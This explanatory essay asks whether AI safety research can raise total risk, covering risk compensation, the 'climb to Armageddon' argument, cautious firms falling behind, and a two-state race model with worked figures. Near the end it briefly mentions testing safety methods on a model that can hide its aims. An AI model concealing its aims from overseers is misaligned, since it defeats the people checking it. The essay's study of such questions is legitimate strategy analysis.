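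The best reply is that a safety solution can raise risk even if leaders only sometimes wait for one before deploying. Anthropic's pause on general releases in November 2026 shows that a company sometimes does wait. Suppose a solution directly removes 0.05 points of risk, but brings deployment forward by ten weeks if leaders were waiting for it. If each week of earlier deployment adds 0.01 points, the solution does more harm than good when the chance that they were waiting exceeds one half. That chance is probably well above one half for a fault that would embarrass a company in front of customers, and much lower for one that would show up only in rare conditions.

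Wei Dai also considers Christiano's defence of RLHF, that work on a visible problem can be a step towards work on a hidden one, and would ask him whether even less visible problems might be safer and more valuable to work on. They might be, but some may be neglected for good reasons. A commenter suggested that many of the philosophical ones could wait until people had built an AI that accepts correction. A funder who follows Wei Dai's advice therefore accepts less certainty that the problem matters in exchange for less acceleration.

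### Safety measures that postpone failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* that preventing small failures can do harm even if powerful AI arrives no sooner. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Without it she will fall soon and break a few bones, but with it she will fall from higher up and may die, so giving her the chalk would be wrong.

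Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen. (They suggest defining this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful you expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse you should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

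Cappelen and colleagues argue that failure is certain because every safeguard depends on fallible people or devices, and because near-perfect safety requires fine control while causing damage does not. This is an obvious claim for critics to dispute, but the paper's conclusion can hold even if failure is somewhat less than certain. If an early failure would kill one million people and a later one 10 million, a measure that prevents some failures and delays the rest would have to prevent failure altogether more than 90% of the time to reduce expected deaths.

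The weaker premise is that the overall outcome is worse if the AI is more powerful when it first fails. A climber who breaks her leg stops climbing, but AI developers may carry on after an accident. People would then suffer both the early failure and the later one. Cappelen and colleagues discuss this objection using the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first attack bigger, but it is clearly right if the other attacks will happen anyway.

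They reply that nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen, and that an early one might lead people to take precautions. The argument then holds only if early accidents are very effective warnings. Suppose an accident would reduce the chance of extinction from 10% to 8%, while the safety measure that prevents the accident would reduce it only to 9%. Extinction would then be less likely if the measure were withheld. But nobody has shown that accidents reduce the risk this much, and a funder who counted on it would be relying on a forecast at least as speculative as any estimate of acceleration.

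Some measures also reduce the harm from a failure. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell. Cappelen and colleagues accept that handles could be a great idea. An AI safeguard would be similar if it both prevented mistakes and limited what a misbehaving system could reach.

### Safeguards that only careful companies adopt

A 2026 forum post, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) It also has four premises:

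1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster.
2. Cautious companies develop AI more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious companies adopt more of the safety standards that researchers propose.

If only the cautious companies adopt new tests and safeguards, each one slows the companies everyone should want in front. If two companies start level and new safeguards slow the cautious one by 10%, it will be about ten weeks behind after two years. Investors and self-improving AI then widen the gap.

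The author thinks the second premise, that caution slows a company down, is perhaps the weakest. That seems right, since the author accepts that the leading companies have similar capabilities despite large differences in safety. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, credits it with both a relatively strong safety culture and very good models. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) holds that building artificial general intelligence is faster and easier without regard for safety. Both views could be right if the safety measures adopted so far have slowed companies only a little and later ones slow them a lot.

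The best reply is therefore that developers can recover the cost of safeguards their customers want. RLHF spread throughout the industry because it improved the product, and business customers may prefer a supplier that is less likely to leak their data. The post's bad scenario is much more plausible for an expensive safeguard that no customer wants. Regulation is not the only remedy. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) argues that a supplier of computing power with enough market power can influence developers' safety choices, and that governments can do so through industrial policy.

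The post's concern is mostly with tests that reveal a danger. Such a test gives a careful company a reason to wait, which backfires if its rivals ignore the result. Wei Dai is mostly worried about methods that remove a danger, because if everyone had been waiting on account of that danger, they would lose their reason to wait even though other dangers remained.

### When a safer technology raises total risk

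*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states that race to use a risky technology. Their knowledge grows unpredictably. In each period, a state can wait, use the most capable version it has, or use a weaker one that it understands better. Using a more capable version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well.

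In this model, making a given version safer directly lowers the risk, but it also encourages a state to use a riskier version. This risk compensation can outweigh the direct benefit.

A simplified example with a single decision shows how. A cautious version wins half the time and has a 2% risk of disaster. A bold version wins 70% of the time. With the payoffs of the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, where e is enmity, each version is worth:

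(1 − disaster risk) × (1 − e × chance of losing)

With e = 0.5, the cautious version is worth 0.98 × 0.75 = 0.735. A bold version with a 20% disaster risk is worth 0.68, so the state stays cautious. If research halves that risk, the bold version is worth 0.765, and the state switches to it.

| Disaster risk of the bold version | Actual risk, e = 0.5 | Actual risk, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% (cautious) | 20% (bold) |
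| 10% | 10% (bold) | 10% (bold) |
| 1% | 1% (bold) | 1% (bold) |

At moderate enmity, research that halves the bold version's risk leads the state to switch to that version, which makes a disaster five times as likely. At full enmity, the state was already using the bold version, so the same research halves the risk of disaster.

Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in their fuller model. Once a technology is safe enough, any further safety improvement lowers total risk, and that point comes sooner when enmity is high. Safety research therefore helps most reliably in the most hostile races, though only because competitors already take so much risk. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents related work, concludes that safety research is plausibly extremely important but may not be enough on its own.

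Road safety offers evidence about real behaviour. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because drivers took more risks. Some of his data suggested that the rules had saved people in cars but led to more pedestrian deaths.

A Munich taxi company gave some of its cars anti-lock brakes. Those cars had about as many accidents as the others, and observers found that the drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply. Accidents fell when the company made drivers pay part of the repair costs.

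Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied American seat-belt laws and found that greater belt use saved lives, with no significant sign that drivers became more reckless. Risk compensation evidently varies a lot between safety measures and doesn't always cancel the benefit. AI companies may be more prone to it than drivers, because a driver is usually in the car that crashes, while most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm don't work for the company that caused it.

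### When the direct effect survives

A legal requirement can prevent risk compensation if it limits the risk itself. Suppose the law in the simplified example forbids any version with a disaster risk above 2%. Reducing the bold version's risk from 20% to 10% then changes nothing, because it would still be illegal, while reducing it to 1% lowers the total risk. A rule that only required a particular safety technique would be less reliable, because developers could use the technique and still build something more dangerous, much as the taxi drivers took more risks with their brakes.

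If every company adopts a safety method, careful companies don't fall behind by using it, which answers the forum post's worry. But all the companies may still respond by taking more risk. This is least likely to offset the method's direct benefit where companies would have released their most powerful system anyway, because they have no riskier option to switch to.

Safety work also keeps its direct effect if the problem it solves would not have stopped deployment. Part of the example grant fits this case. Getting current models to follow instructions more faithfully fixes a fault that customers notice, so it probably speeds up product releases. But finding out whether the method still works on a model that can hide its aims would not remove an obstacle to any launch. A funder could pay for the second project and leave the first to the companies, which have strong reason to do it themselves.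 However, companies have little reason to adopt a solution to a problem they would have ignored, so the funder would also need the solution to be very cheap to adopt, or a regulator to require it.
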